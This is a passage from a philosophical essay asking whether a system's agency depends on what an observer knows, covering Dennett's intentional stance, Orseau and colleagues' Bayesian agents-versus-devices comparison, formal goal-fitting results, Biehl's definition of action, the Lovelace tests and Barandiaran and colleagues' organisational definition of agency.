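On a prediction test, a goal counts only if ascribing it lets the observer predict something that would have been harder to predict without it. This also rules out the falling stone, even though it would succeed at a goal of reaching the ground. Dennett gives the example of a lectern. Someone could say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone already knew that, and the belief and desire were chosen to match. The test is a better filter than asking whether a thing gets round obstacles or spends energy, but it is still loose, since lightning can pass it. An electrician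 told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best, and used this idea to work out how to protect a water pump.

### What goals add when the workings are known

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) reached a similar view through programming. He thought that ascribing beliefs and wants was easiest for machines whose structure is known, but "most useful when applied to entities whose structure is very incompletely known".

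McCarthy gives six reasons why describing a program's goals and beliefs can help even when the observer has a complete listing of its code. The listing does not show the program's current state. Simulating the program could be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations may be enough to establish a general statement about its behaviour. The program's goals may be easier to understand than its code. They may also be closer to what the designer had in mind, which helps in finding faults. Finally, the difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

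McCarthy treats all six as ways to cope with limits on what people can find out, predict or generalise. He is plainly right about slow simulations, but less convincing about comparing programs. An engineer who could predict every output of two programs might still find it quickest to report that one wrongly believes the printer is busy. Nothing is hidden from this engineer, who talks of beliefs only for convenience.

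McCarthy also describes a world whose mechanism everyone could know completely, the Game of Life. It is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns can act as computers and copy themselves, so McCarthy imagines robots made of such patterns. Each robot could know the rule and the starting position of the whole world, but its simulation would run slower than the world, so it could never catch up with the present. No shortcut could work for every pattern either, because a robot could use the shortcut to predict its own behaviour and then do something else. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would have to predict the others by ascribing purposes and beliefs to them. If he is right, limited computing power is enough to make describing goals useful, even to an observer who knows the whole mechanism.

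In other cases, the observer has enough facts and computing power to predict from the mechanism. Yoav Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, points out that we could describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent. On this description, the switch passes current whenever it believes that we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. Shoham finds this coherent but useless, because we understand the switch well enough to describe it more simply. We don't understand people or robots as well, so he thinks that mental terms are often the most convenient ones for them.

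Most people who use a light switch could not draw its circuit. They know only which position turns the light on. When an observer has a short rule like this from input to output, describing a goal adds nothing to the prediction, whether or not the observer knows how the wiring works.

The thermostat is a borderline case. McCarthy credits a simple one with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but they are modestly useful because the same three describe all thermostats, which measure temperature in many different ways. Dennett points out that even these beliefs may attribute too much. The same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to one, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat.

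### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of description. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, without mentioning goals. Under an agent description, the system has a particular goal and usually does what best achieves it.

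In informal examples, the better description depends on the system. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. AlphaGo's policy network can choose moves just by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. Even so, describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. For a thermostat, "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither description has a clear advantage.

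An observer rarely has just one device in mind, so the calculation uses a mixture of them:

P(moves | device) = *w*₁ P(moves | device 1) + *w*₂ P(moves | device 2) + …

Each weight *w* is the observer's prior probability for that device, and the weights add up to 1. The observer builds a mixture of agents with different goals in the same way. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability, so Bayes' rule becomes

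P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

The test case was a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is treated as a device, it reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves give 24 contexts, and so 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables of responses. If it is treated as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, making mistakes at some unknown rate.

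The experimenters chose the triangle's paths. Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of a path's likelihood, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | More probable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
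| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The gap of 6.85 on the direct route means the path was about 940 times as likely under the agent description. On the roundabout route, the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It still qualified as an agent because reaching that balloon at all was hard.

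When a goal changes, the result depends on what the observer assumes agents can do. The triangle set off for the magenta balloon but then went to the green one. If agents must keep a single goal, the agent score is 92.14 and the device description predicts better. Orseau and colleagues therefore used a version in which agents occasionally switch. Similarly, the wall-follower looks as if it wants to avoid walls, but the agent description could not include that goal because it was not one of the four.

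Both descriptions predict the random path poorly. An observer who gave each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 138.63 over the 100 steps, which is better than either description. Yet the triangle comes out as a device with 92% probability, because the calculation includes no third option. Under the two-part account, the random triangle is also not an agent, but the reason is that its behaviour is not effective.

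### The same moves seen by two observers

The following illustration uses the formulas of Orseau and colleagues with invented numbers. Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, and each is the single best move for reaching the red balloon. When every step has exactly one best move, the likelihood for a given goal is

P(moves | goal) = (1/3)^*m* / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *m*)]

where *T* is the number of moves, *m* is the number of mistakes, and C(*T*, *m*) is the number of ways of choosing *m* moves out of *T*. With ten moves and no mistakes, this is 1/11. The observer gives each of the four goals a probability of 1/4, so the red balloon contributes 1/44, or about 0.023. The other goals add almost nothing if most of the moves are mistakes for them.

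Now suppose that the ten moves fall in five contexts, and that the triangle meets each context twice and responds in the same way both times. The device likelihood for each context is

6 × *n*₁! × *n*₂! × *n*₃! × *n*₄! / (*n* + 3)!

where *n* is the number of visits and *n*₁ to *n*₄ count how often the triangle made each of the four moves. Here it comes to 6 × 2 / 120, or 1/10. In other words, the observer gives the first response a probability of 1/4 and, having seen it once, gives a repeat a probability of 2/5. Over five contexts the likelihood is (1/10)⁵, or 0.00001. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.00001), which is above 0.999.

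A second observer has seen a printout of the triangle's program. If the triangle is a device, this observer's prior probability that it runs the exact table of responses that produced the moves is 50%. That table predicts all ten moves with certainty, so the likelihood of the moves given a device rises to about 0.5, and the probability of an agent falls to 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.5), or about 0.04. The triangle behaves the same way for both observers, who differ only in what they know about its mechanism. Even a prior of about 2.3% on the right table would have been enough to make an agent and a device equally probable.

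This supports the practical claim that goals are most useful to an observer who cannot see the mechanism. But the fall to 0.04 also depends on the second observer being unsure about the goal. If an observer knew exactly which table the triangle would follow as a device, and knew that as an agent it would head for the red balloon without mistakes, both descriptions would predict every move. Both likelihoods would then be 1, and the probability of an agent would stay at 50%. Knowing the mechanism lowers that probability only to the extent that the goal predicts the moves less well than the mechanism does. The two-part account is stricter, because under it a fully transparent system is not an agent even when its goal predicts its behaviour perfectly.

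The result also depends on how varied the circumstances are and how many goals the observer considers. If the triangle walks straight to the balloon across empty cells, all ten moves may fall in one context. The device likelihood is then about 0.0035, and the probability of an agent is 0.87. With a thousand possible goals instead of four, that probability drops below 0.03, but in the case with five contexts it would still be about 0.90. In the five-context case, each extra context makes the moves ten times less likely under the device description, while the same goal covers them all.

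The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, makes the same point without the arithmetic. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs. Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal anything common to all these behaviours but not to the animal's others. Their common goal unifies them. A simple thermostat has no such variety for a goal to unify, because it works one switch in response to one reading.

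Orseau and colleagues also consider an observer with unlimited computing power, who counts every possible program as a device and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. This observer can describe any agent as a device by writing a program that contains a general planner and the agent's goal. The planner is the same for every agent, so the device description is at most a fixed amount longer than the agent description. Giving slow programs less weight restores the advantage of describing a goal, because planning takes time. But the agent description isn't penalised for planning time, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and the researchers suggest penalising long goals more heavily to compensate. The calculation therefore needs an assumption about how heavily to penalise computation.

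### Interpretations that only have to fit

Other researchers have asked whether a system's behaviour is consistent with pursuing a goal, without asking whether the goal helps to predict that behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, pair a system with an imagined environment that contains a success signal. This interpretation fits if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment. The environment represents what the system believes as well as what it wants, and need not resemble the real one.

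By this standard, every system has some interpretation that fits. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, then anything it does is optimal. Requiring the system's behaviour to be the only optimal one excludes such trivial cases, but *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that a system passes this stricter test for some environment exactly when its behaviour is deterministic. For any deterministic system, there is an environment in which even one departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. A random system fails the test because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, then so is each of them.

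The goal "do exactly what you do" fits both a dog and a light switch, if each responds in a fixed way, so fit alone cannot separate them. McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to attempts, like that of Orseau and colleagues, to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour. A defender of Orseau and colleagues' calculation can answer that this goal takes as long to describe as the full table of responses, so a prior that favours short goals gives it little weight. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent's behaviour with such a goal would be fruitful, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot yet identify the systems for which the intentional stance is more productive than the physical one.

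In McGregor and colleagues' framework, an observer may ascribe beliefs that the agent would not report. Suppose someone has to get a message to a friend and sends a letter, which arrives nine times out of ten. If it arrives, the friend stays at home, and if not, the friend leaves for the station. The sender can now make one more attempt in person. The best choice is the station, although the friend is probably at home, because a second message there would achieve nothing. The sender therefore acts as if certain that the letter was lost, but would not claim to be certain if asked. The general result is that an interpretation that fits now will still fit later if the observer updates the ascribed beliefs by Bayes' rule and also supposes that success has not yet happened.

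Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, apply a consistency test to a machine's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the problem of earning rewards in a world whose state one cannot see directly. They assign each internal state a set of probabilities about an imagined world. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the new probabilities must be those Bayes' rule gives. The machine's output must always be the best action given its current probabilities.

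In Biehl and Virgo's example, the machine stores a number *m* between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if *m* is below 0.1188, and 2 otherwise. If *m* is 0 and the machine receives input 1, a formula changes *m* to 0.25. They interpret *m* as the probability that an imagined world with two states is in state 1. An *m* of 0 therefore represents certainty that the world is in state 2, and the machine outputs 1. This action moves the world to either state with equal probability, and input 1 is three times as likely if the new state is state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 after input 1 is 1/4, which matches the new value of *m*.

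This test requires neither part of the two-part account. The observer must know the machine's internal dynamics, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption, so the machine can be an agent even when nothing about it is hidden. The machine also doesn't have to be effective, because its imagined world can differ from the real one. A person with coherent plans based on a delusion could pass the test even if they failed at everything they attempted.

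### Expecting a goal to hold in new situations

A description that has predicted a system well so far may fail later. A commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a LessWrong essay defending Dennett's view, raised this objection to arguments that an AI system may do something new and disastrous once it is released, because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system, and all the evidence comes from situations without a disaster, why should the stance still work in a situation that leads to one?

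Another commenter replied that observers can require that a model of a system's goals both fit its past behaviour and predict its behaviour in new situations. Building such a model requires further assumptions about how the system works inside and what it tends to learn. These assumptions explain why the model should keep working, while the intentional stance still explains what people mean by "agent". The commenter thus answers the objection about the meaning of the word, but concedes that calling something an agent does not explain why its behaviour will continue.

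The table of responses and the goal of reaching the red balloon both predict the triangle's first ten moves, so those moves cannot show which description is right. If someone then moves the balloon across the grid, an observer who trusts the table expects the triangle to respond to each context as before, while an observer who trusts the goal expects it to change course. Moving the balloon can therefore show which observer is right, and causal definitions of agency rely on interventions like this.

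An observer may have grounds for trusting a description of a goal before testing it. Dennett imagines travellers who find strange creatures on a distant planet. If the travellers know that natural selection has operated there, they can expect the creatures to respond well to common events in their environment, and can start to work out what the creatures want. They have less reason to expect good responses to rare events. For example, a moth that finds its way well enough at night may circle a lamp until it is exhausted.

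For new inputs, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends understanding how the system produces its behaviour. To expect the system to succeed in a new situation, an observer needs to know something about its origin or workings, as the visitor in the car did about the friend. But an observer who knows enough to work out every step no longer needs the goal to predict what the system will do.

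## Does agency come and go with what the observer knows?

Under the two-part account, a system stops being an agent for an observer who can follow and override its every step, although the system itself has not changed and is still effective. An observer who can make no sense of a system might take it for an agent whether or not it achieves anything, but the account requires effective behaviour as well as hidden workings.

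### Storms, tornadoes and clever software

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty* comes close to saying that an observer's ignorance is enough for agency, provided that the observer cannot even assign probabilities to the outcomes (Knightian uncertainty). A commenter used this idea to explain why the weather no longer seems like an agent. Forecasts are good enough to plan a picnic by, but nobody has a model that predicts what people will say at the picnic.

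Ancient people had no such forecasts and saw gods behind storms and seas, which another commenter took as support for the essay. But a modern walker who has never looked at a forecast does not suspect a god behind a squall. The walker may not know how squalls form but believes they have ordinary physical causes, and that belief seems to matter more than any ability to predict them.

A more careful proposal in the same discussion was that something feels like an agent when an observer's predictions about it are clearly better than chance but occasionally badly wrong. Storm forecasts fit this description well, so by this proposal the weather would again feel like an agent.

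The essay's author also imagined someone fleeing a tornado who keeps misjudging its path and ending up back in danger. To that person, the tornado would seem to have a mind of its own. A critic replied that a tornado wouldn't follow anyone by chance, so if it kept turning towards a person who dodged, that would be evidence that something was steering it. The author then supposed that the person's movements disturb the air and make the tornado follow. The critic thought this simply assumed the improbable pursuit.

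The critic is right that the tornado seems like an agent because it keeps arriving where the person is, and so appears effective at catching them. A tornado that wandered just as unpredictably over empty fields would not give the same impression. If the person discovered the link between the tornado's path and their own movements, they could predict where it would go and lead it wherever they liked. Under the two-part account, it would then stop being an agent for them.

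Software can also seem to have agency when it succeeds. One commenter remembered using the text editor Emacs to replace "blue" with "red" and finding that it had also changed "Blue" to "Red" and "BLUE" to "RED". The commenter was surprised that the editor had done the job better than expected, and felt the same sense of agency as when a program misbehaves.

### Actions that nobody can trace

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) gives a mathematical treatment of actions whose causes are out of view. Biehl starts with the puzzle of what it means for an agent to act. If fixed laws, possibly with some randomness, determine everything that happens in a world, then nothing in that world can make anything happen beyond what the laws already bring about.

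Biehl observes that people usually speak of actions when an event comes from a limited region, such as an animal's body, whose mechanism they cannot observe or do not understand. Lightning used to look like Zeus punishing people. Now that physicists have explained it, hardly anyone considers it more special than a falling apple. Biehl believes that human actions would also stop seeming special to an observer with the senses and computing power to follow an entire brain.

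The definition compares two possible histories of the world in which everything outside the system is the same at one moment, but the system itself differs at the next. Suppose a shopkeeper is deciding whether to close early. The street looks the same in both histories, but a slight difference in the shopkeeper's brain leads the shopkeeper to close early in only one of them. Nobody in the street, however clever, could have predicted which would happen, because everything there, including their own brains, was the same in both. Biehl calls such actions fundamental. Other events are actions only for observers who happen to lack the means to predict them.

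Biehl points out that this reasoning would make all random events actions, and fundamental ones, because a truly random event has no causes and so no possible observer could predict it. Biehl does not want this result, because nothing inside the system leads to a random event. One remedy would be to count an event as an action only if an observer outside the universe, who could see everything in it, could predict it. Biehl instead relies on the choice of which patterns count as entities, since only entities can act.

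Under the measure Biehl proposes, an entity is a pattern in space and time whose parts all make one another more probable. For every way of dividing the pattern into parts, it must be true that

log [P(whole) / (P(part 1) × P(part 2) × …)] > 0

If a fair coin lands heads next to a stone, and neither affects the other, their joint probability equals the product of their separate probabilities. The ratio of the joint probability to that product is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the stone and the toss do not form an entity, and the toss is not an action of such an entity.

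But the measure does not exclude every random event. Suppose a marble starts in tube A or tube B with equal probability. From A it drops into cup 1 or cup 2, and from B into cup 3 or cup 4, again with equal probability. The history "A, then cup 1" has probability 1/4. Its parts have probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/8. The ratio is 2, so its logarithm is positive and the history is an entity. The same is true of "A, then cup 2". If the surroundings are the same in both histories, dropping into cup 1 meets Biehl's definition of an action, although chance alone decided between the cups. The measure excludes events unconnected with the rest of the pattern, but a random event with a lasting result is connected with that result.

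Biehl calls the definition deliberately weak and treats pursuing a goal as a further requirement for being an agent. The marble would therefore act without being an agent. That seems right, and it means that a hidden or missing cause is not enough to make something an agent.

### A heater that tosses a coin

A random system can also have large effects and still achieve nothing. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) give three conditions for agency that a random system can meet. They write *S* for the state available to the system, *A* for its action and *S′* for the next state, and measure uncertainty in bits.

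- *Choice*: H(A | S) > 0. Someone who knows the state is still uncertain about the action.
- *Effect*: MI(A; S′ | S) > 0. Learning the action tells them something about the next state that the present state did not.
- *Asymmetry*: H(S′ | S, A) and H(S, A | S′) differ. Predicting the result from the state and action is easier or harder than working backwards from the result.

In a simplified example, a heater tosses a fair coin every hour, turning on for heads and off for tails. The room is warm an hour after the heater turns on and cold an hour after it turns off, whatever the temperature was before. The present temperature does not help anyone guess the toss, so H(A | S) is 1 bit. The toss determines the next temperature, so MI(A; S′ | S) is also 1 bit. Someone who knows the present temperature and the toss can predict the next temperature with certainty, so the first uncertainty is 0 bits.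 Someone who knows only the next temperature can work out the toss but not the temperature before it, so the second uncertainty is 1 bit. The heater therefore meets all three conditions.

By one measure, the heater even resembles a trained machine. Hafez and colleagues calculate the information that state and action provide about the result, as a share of the total uncertainty in all three. This share was about 0.33 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that had learned by trial and error, and it is 1/3 for the heater. Yet a person who wants a warm room gets one half the time, which is no better than they would expect from tossing the coin themselves.

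An ordinary thermostat does far better but fails the choice condition, because the temperature determines whether it turns on. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position fails too. Hafez and colleagues count chatbots as having choice because they pick each word partly at random. If a user turned this randomness off, the chatbot would no longer meet the conditions for agency, even if its answers were just as good.

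The choice condition also depends on what the observer includes in the state. Most random number generators in computers follow a fixed rule from a starting number, called a seed. If such a generator replaces the heater's coin, an observer who leaves the seed out of *S* finds 1 bit of choice, and an observer who includes it finds none. In this sense the heater's agency depends on what the observer knows, but neither observer has any reason to think the heater is trying to do anything.

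Hafez and colleagues describe agency in words as the capacity to act on predictions, which the heater lacks. But their conditions measure only whether its actions vary and make a difference. To exclude the heater, they would need another condition specifying which differences an agent must make, and that requires an ordering of outcomes and a baseline.

The constitutive claim therefore fails when the observer is merely ignorant of the workings and doesn't also see success. Ignorance alone doesn't support the practical claim either, since anyone who predicts that the heater will do what warms the room is wrong half the time, while assuming that it switches at random gives the correct odds. The psychological claim has slightly more support, because people do swear at misbehaving computers as if at an enemy, although most don't feel this way about dice or squalls.

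### When the observer catches up

Suppose Bob watches Alice look for cheese in an unfamiliar building. At first he expects her to find it but cannot say which way she will go. He then studies a floor plan and can guess some of her turns. Finally he gets a complete description of how she makes decisions and a computer fast enough to apply it, and he predicts every step. Demski describes this spectrum, and by the end of it Alice's Vingean agency has vanished.

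Demski thought such an Alice could still have Vingean agency, like the ants in his kitchen, from the perspective of someone who knows less than Bob. But then Bob's own knowledge would no longer determine whether she is an agent.

Alan Turing had described a similar change in 1948, in a report called *Intelligent Machinery*. He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. He said we might not be tempted to see intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them had found out its rules.

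Turing's two reasons nearly match the two parts of the account, except that he refers to a plan rather than effectiveness. They also cover both the engine whose replies an observer has worked out and the die, which has no plan. But he was writing about intelligence, and about when people see it, so his remark supports only a psychological claim.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) set out to change how readers judged a program by explaining how it worked. The program, also called ELIZA, held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords and rearranged the user's sentence around them. For example, it could turn "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, without any information about what they meant. Weizenbaum expected that once readers understood this, they would think "I could have written that" and regard the program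 as a curiosity rather than as intelligent.

ELIZA is a poor test of whether hidden workings matter on their own, because learning how it works also makes it seem less successful. Its users assumed that it had background knowledge and a reason for each question, but Weizenbaum points out that they supplied these themselves. Someone who reads the rules learns both how ELIZA produces its replies and that it was never following the conversation. A chess program is a better test, since it wins just as often after its opponent has read the code.

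People did lower their opinion of chess programs. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, critics objected that it had relied on brute-force calculation. This is an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. A commenter on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* suggested that the essay's idea could explain the effect. That explanation works for programmers who have read the code, but less well for speech recognition, which came to seem like ordinary engineering as it spread, even though most users understood it no better than before. Familiarity may explain that change better than understanding does. Wanting to keep a special place for humans could also explain part of the effect.

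The evidence from the AI effect is also about the word "intelligence" rather than "agency". A person can deny that a chess program is intelligent and still say that it is trying to trap their queen.

### Tests that ask the designer

One proposed test of machine minds requires that the machine's designer be unable to explain its output. Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer in 1843, held that it could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) turned her remark into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. A machine passes if it produces an output through a process it can repeat, which rules out a hardware fluke, and neither its designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so.

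Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that no machine can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. The objection applies even to machines that learn, because the designer could work out what data must have led to the output.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what an explanation has to include. The engineers who train a large neural network can describe its training data and the rule that adjusted the network. If that is enough, the network fails the test. If they must trace why it wrote a particular sentence, they usually can't, so it passes. It would pass with almost any sentence, because the three conditions don't require the output to be good.

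Bringsjord does seem to care about quality in practice. Asked in an interview with Mind Matters (2020) what would convince him that a machine had passed, he chose a novel "of the right sort". He would then check that nobody had stored the novel, or passages for it, in the machine beforehand, since that would easily explain even an excellent novel.

Riedl replaced the test with one that a machine can pass even if its designer understands everything about it. A human evaluator asks for a type of work and sets conditions, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee checks that the request is reasonable for an average person. The machine succeeds if the evaluator is satisfied that it has met the conditions, and the evaluator can keep adding conditions until it fails. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*,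 moved further away from testing what the designer knows by asking 46 students to tell AI-generated pictures from human ones and to rate how much they liked them.

The original test therefore requires a machine's workings to be hidden but doesn't require the machine to be effective, and Riedl's test does the reverse. Both are tests of creativity or intelligence, so neither settles what an agent is. But the original has the same problem as the heater, because a machine could pass with worthless output. Riedl's version measures something a machine would keep even as its designer came to understand it better.

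### Balloons and entropy

A reader of Demski's essay doubted that agency disappearing under close inspection was troubling. Someone seeing a helium balloon for the first time could use Archimedes' principle and the densities of helium and air to predict that it will rise. With enough computing power, they could make the same prediction by adding up every molecule's collisions with the balloon. That would make density unnecessary, but it wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the concept. The reader thought that every abstraction loses its use in this way when computing the lower level takes little computation.

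Demski replied that agency seemed to him more like entropy, a measure of disorder that physicists cannot make sense of without some notion of uncertainty. The difference is important. Someone who tracks every molecule can still divide the helium's mass by its volume, and will get the same density as everyone else. The entropy of a set of possible arrangements, measured in bits, is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

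where *p* is the probability of each arrangement. For an observer who knows the exact arrangement, one *p* is 1, the others are 0 and the entropy is zero. If agency is like density, full knowledge makes it unnecessary for prediction. If it is like entropy, full knowledge makes it disappear.

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) argues for comparing agency with entropy. When something pursues a goal, many different starting points lead to the same end. A dog's bone ends up buried no matter where the dog found it, and a self-driving car reaches the car park from anywhere in town. The range of possible states shrinks, so entropy falls. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about the starting point must still exist somewhere, and a description of everything would show no fall in entropy and therefore no goal.

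Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass to the left but never to the right, until they are all on the left. If each of ten molecules could start on either side, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible starting arrangements and only one final arrangement. An observer who watches the gas alone sees it lose 10 bits of entropy, and could say that it wants to shrink. But the demon had to record where each molecule came from, so its initially blank memory now holds one of 1,024 possible records. An observer who counts the gas and the memory together finds that the entropy has not changed.

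This shows that the goal depends on where the observer draws the boundary, but not that it depends on the observer's ignorance. Someone who knows the position of every molecule and has read the demon's memory can still consider the gas by itself and ask what would have happened from the other 1,023 starting arrangements. The gas would have ended up on the left in every case, and knowing which arrangement was the real one does not change this.

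Samengo uses ignorance to explain why observers don't see purpose everywhere, even though falls in entropy are so common that almost anything could qualify as purposeful. According to Samengo, observers assign purpose only when the source of order isn't evident or would take too many resources to represent. Someone who has noticed the demon has no need to say that the gas wants to shrink. If the demon works only on some days, that description also starts to give wrong predictions. Samengo's view is close to the two-part account, but as a theory of when describing a goal is worthwhile.

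### What the Martians would miss

In *True Believers*, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything humans do from physics alone, without treating anyone as having beliefs or desires. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of the vocal cords. But the broker could have dialled with another finger or used different words with the same effect on the market. Dennett argued that if the Martians do not see this, they have missed a real pattern in the world.

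He also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They overhear a woman on the telephone telling her husband, who is bringing his boss to dinner, to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by an enormous calculation, and cannot see how the human managed it with so little information.

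The Martians could find the pattern. They have the computing power to rerun the stockbroker's day with small changes, such as a broken telephone, and see how often the order still gets through. Full knowledge of the mechanism is enough to discover that the broker is effective. Dennett later proposed in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing all of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this standard, whether the broker has a goal does not depend on what the Martians know.

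However, real patterns are too common to settle which things are agents. A planet's orbit and a balloon's rise also have short descriptions. Unlike a planet or a balloon, the broker can get around obstacles. An observer can check this by intervening, and the check does not depend on whether the broker's workings are hidden.

The programmer who wrote a food-hunting robot and still credited it with limited agency seems to have had this kind of pattern in mind. Knowing the code did not change the fact that the robot reliably found its food. Another programmer in the same discussion, however, said that developers rarely think of their own code as having a human-like capacity to act, although they find the term "software agent" useful. These are only two people's impressions, so they don't show what programmers generally think. The robot is also not a case of complete knowledge, because its author,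 like AlphaGo's, may know the code without being able to foresee every move. The rook-ending program is a clearer case of complete knowledge, and people may well disagree about it too.

A similar change happens among caregivers. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* cites a nurse who said that trainees learn to treat a difficult patient like an algorithm in need of debugging, so as not to get upset. The paper treats this as a case of seeing less agency in someone. But a nurse can know that a patient will shout when dinner is late and still believe that the patient is able to choose. One critic suggested that people stop blaming when they see that anger will not change the behaviour, which could happen whether or not they can predict it. The critic was also relieved that a person's moral status doesn't depend on a judgement that others can make only in ignorance.

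Knowing more about a system can therefore change how people regard it, which is all the psychological claim requires. The informal reports are mixed, though, and only experiments can show how often this happens. The practical claim holds for every real observer, since nobody has the Martians' computing power. Even for the Martians, a goal would still be the shortest way to state what the broker would do in many different circumstances, though they could predict what would happen in any one of them without it.

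The constitutive claim is harder to defend. Some descriptions of Alice do depend on what Bob knows. She stops being a stranger to him when he gets to know her, even if nothing about her changes, so it isn't enough to object that Bob's learning something leaves Alice as she was. But "she was a stranger to Bob" does not explain why the cheese is gone. "She was looking for it" does, and it still does after Bob has learned to predict her every turn. If somebody had hidden the cheese in another room, she would have gone on looking. A defender could reply that only the mechanism really explains anything, as DiFrisco and Gawne argue about organisms, but would then have to give up using agency to explain behaviour. If agency does explain behaviour, limited visibility is a reason for talking about Alice's agency but not part of what that agency is.

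## Can agency be defined without reference to an observer?

If Alice's agency does not depend on what Bob knows, we should be able to say what about Alice makes her an agent. Some researchers describe how an agent is organised, and others how its behaviour would change in an experiment. If any of them is right, the constitutive claim is wrong, although hidden workings might still help to explain when people call something an agent.

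### Systems that keep themselves going

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde begin with a description they expect nobody to dispute, that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm. They turn this into three conditions.

- *Individuality*: the system itself, and not an observer, draws the line between it and its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of the activity and does not merely undergo it.
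- *Normativity*: the system regulates the activity by norms of its own, so it can fail. A planet cannot fail to follow the laws of physics.

They try out the conditions on five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
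| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A person with a tremor is still an agent in other ways. The definition applies to one kind of interaction with the environment at a time, and the tremor is not something the person does.

The hardest condition to define is that an agent must be the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an agent can, at least some of the time, change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. Someone diving off a cliff does this once, when their leg muscles push them from solid ground into free fall. Supplying the energy is a poor test of agency because the wind does nearly all the work for a gliding bird. Having the most statistical influence on events is also a poor test, because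 the diver and someone who falls off the cliff look the same for almost the whole descent.

Their full definition describes an organisation that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, helps to keep at least one other going, and would run down if left alone. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the reacting chemicals together. Sugar in the water outside affects these reactions but doesn't depend on them, so it belongs to the environment. Whatever would stop the network is bad for it, which gives it a norm. The cell is an agent when it changes how it interacts with the environment in ways that help to keep some of its processes going.

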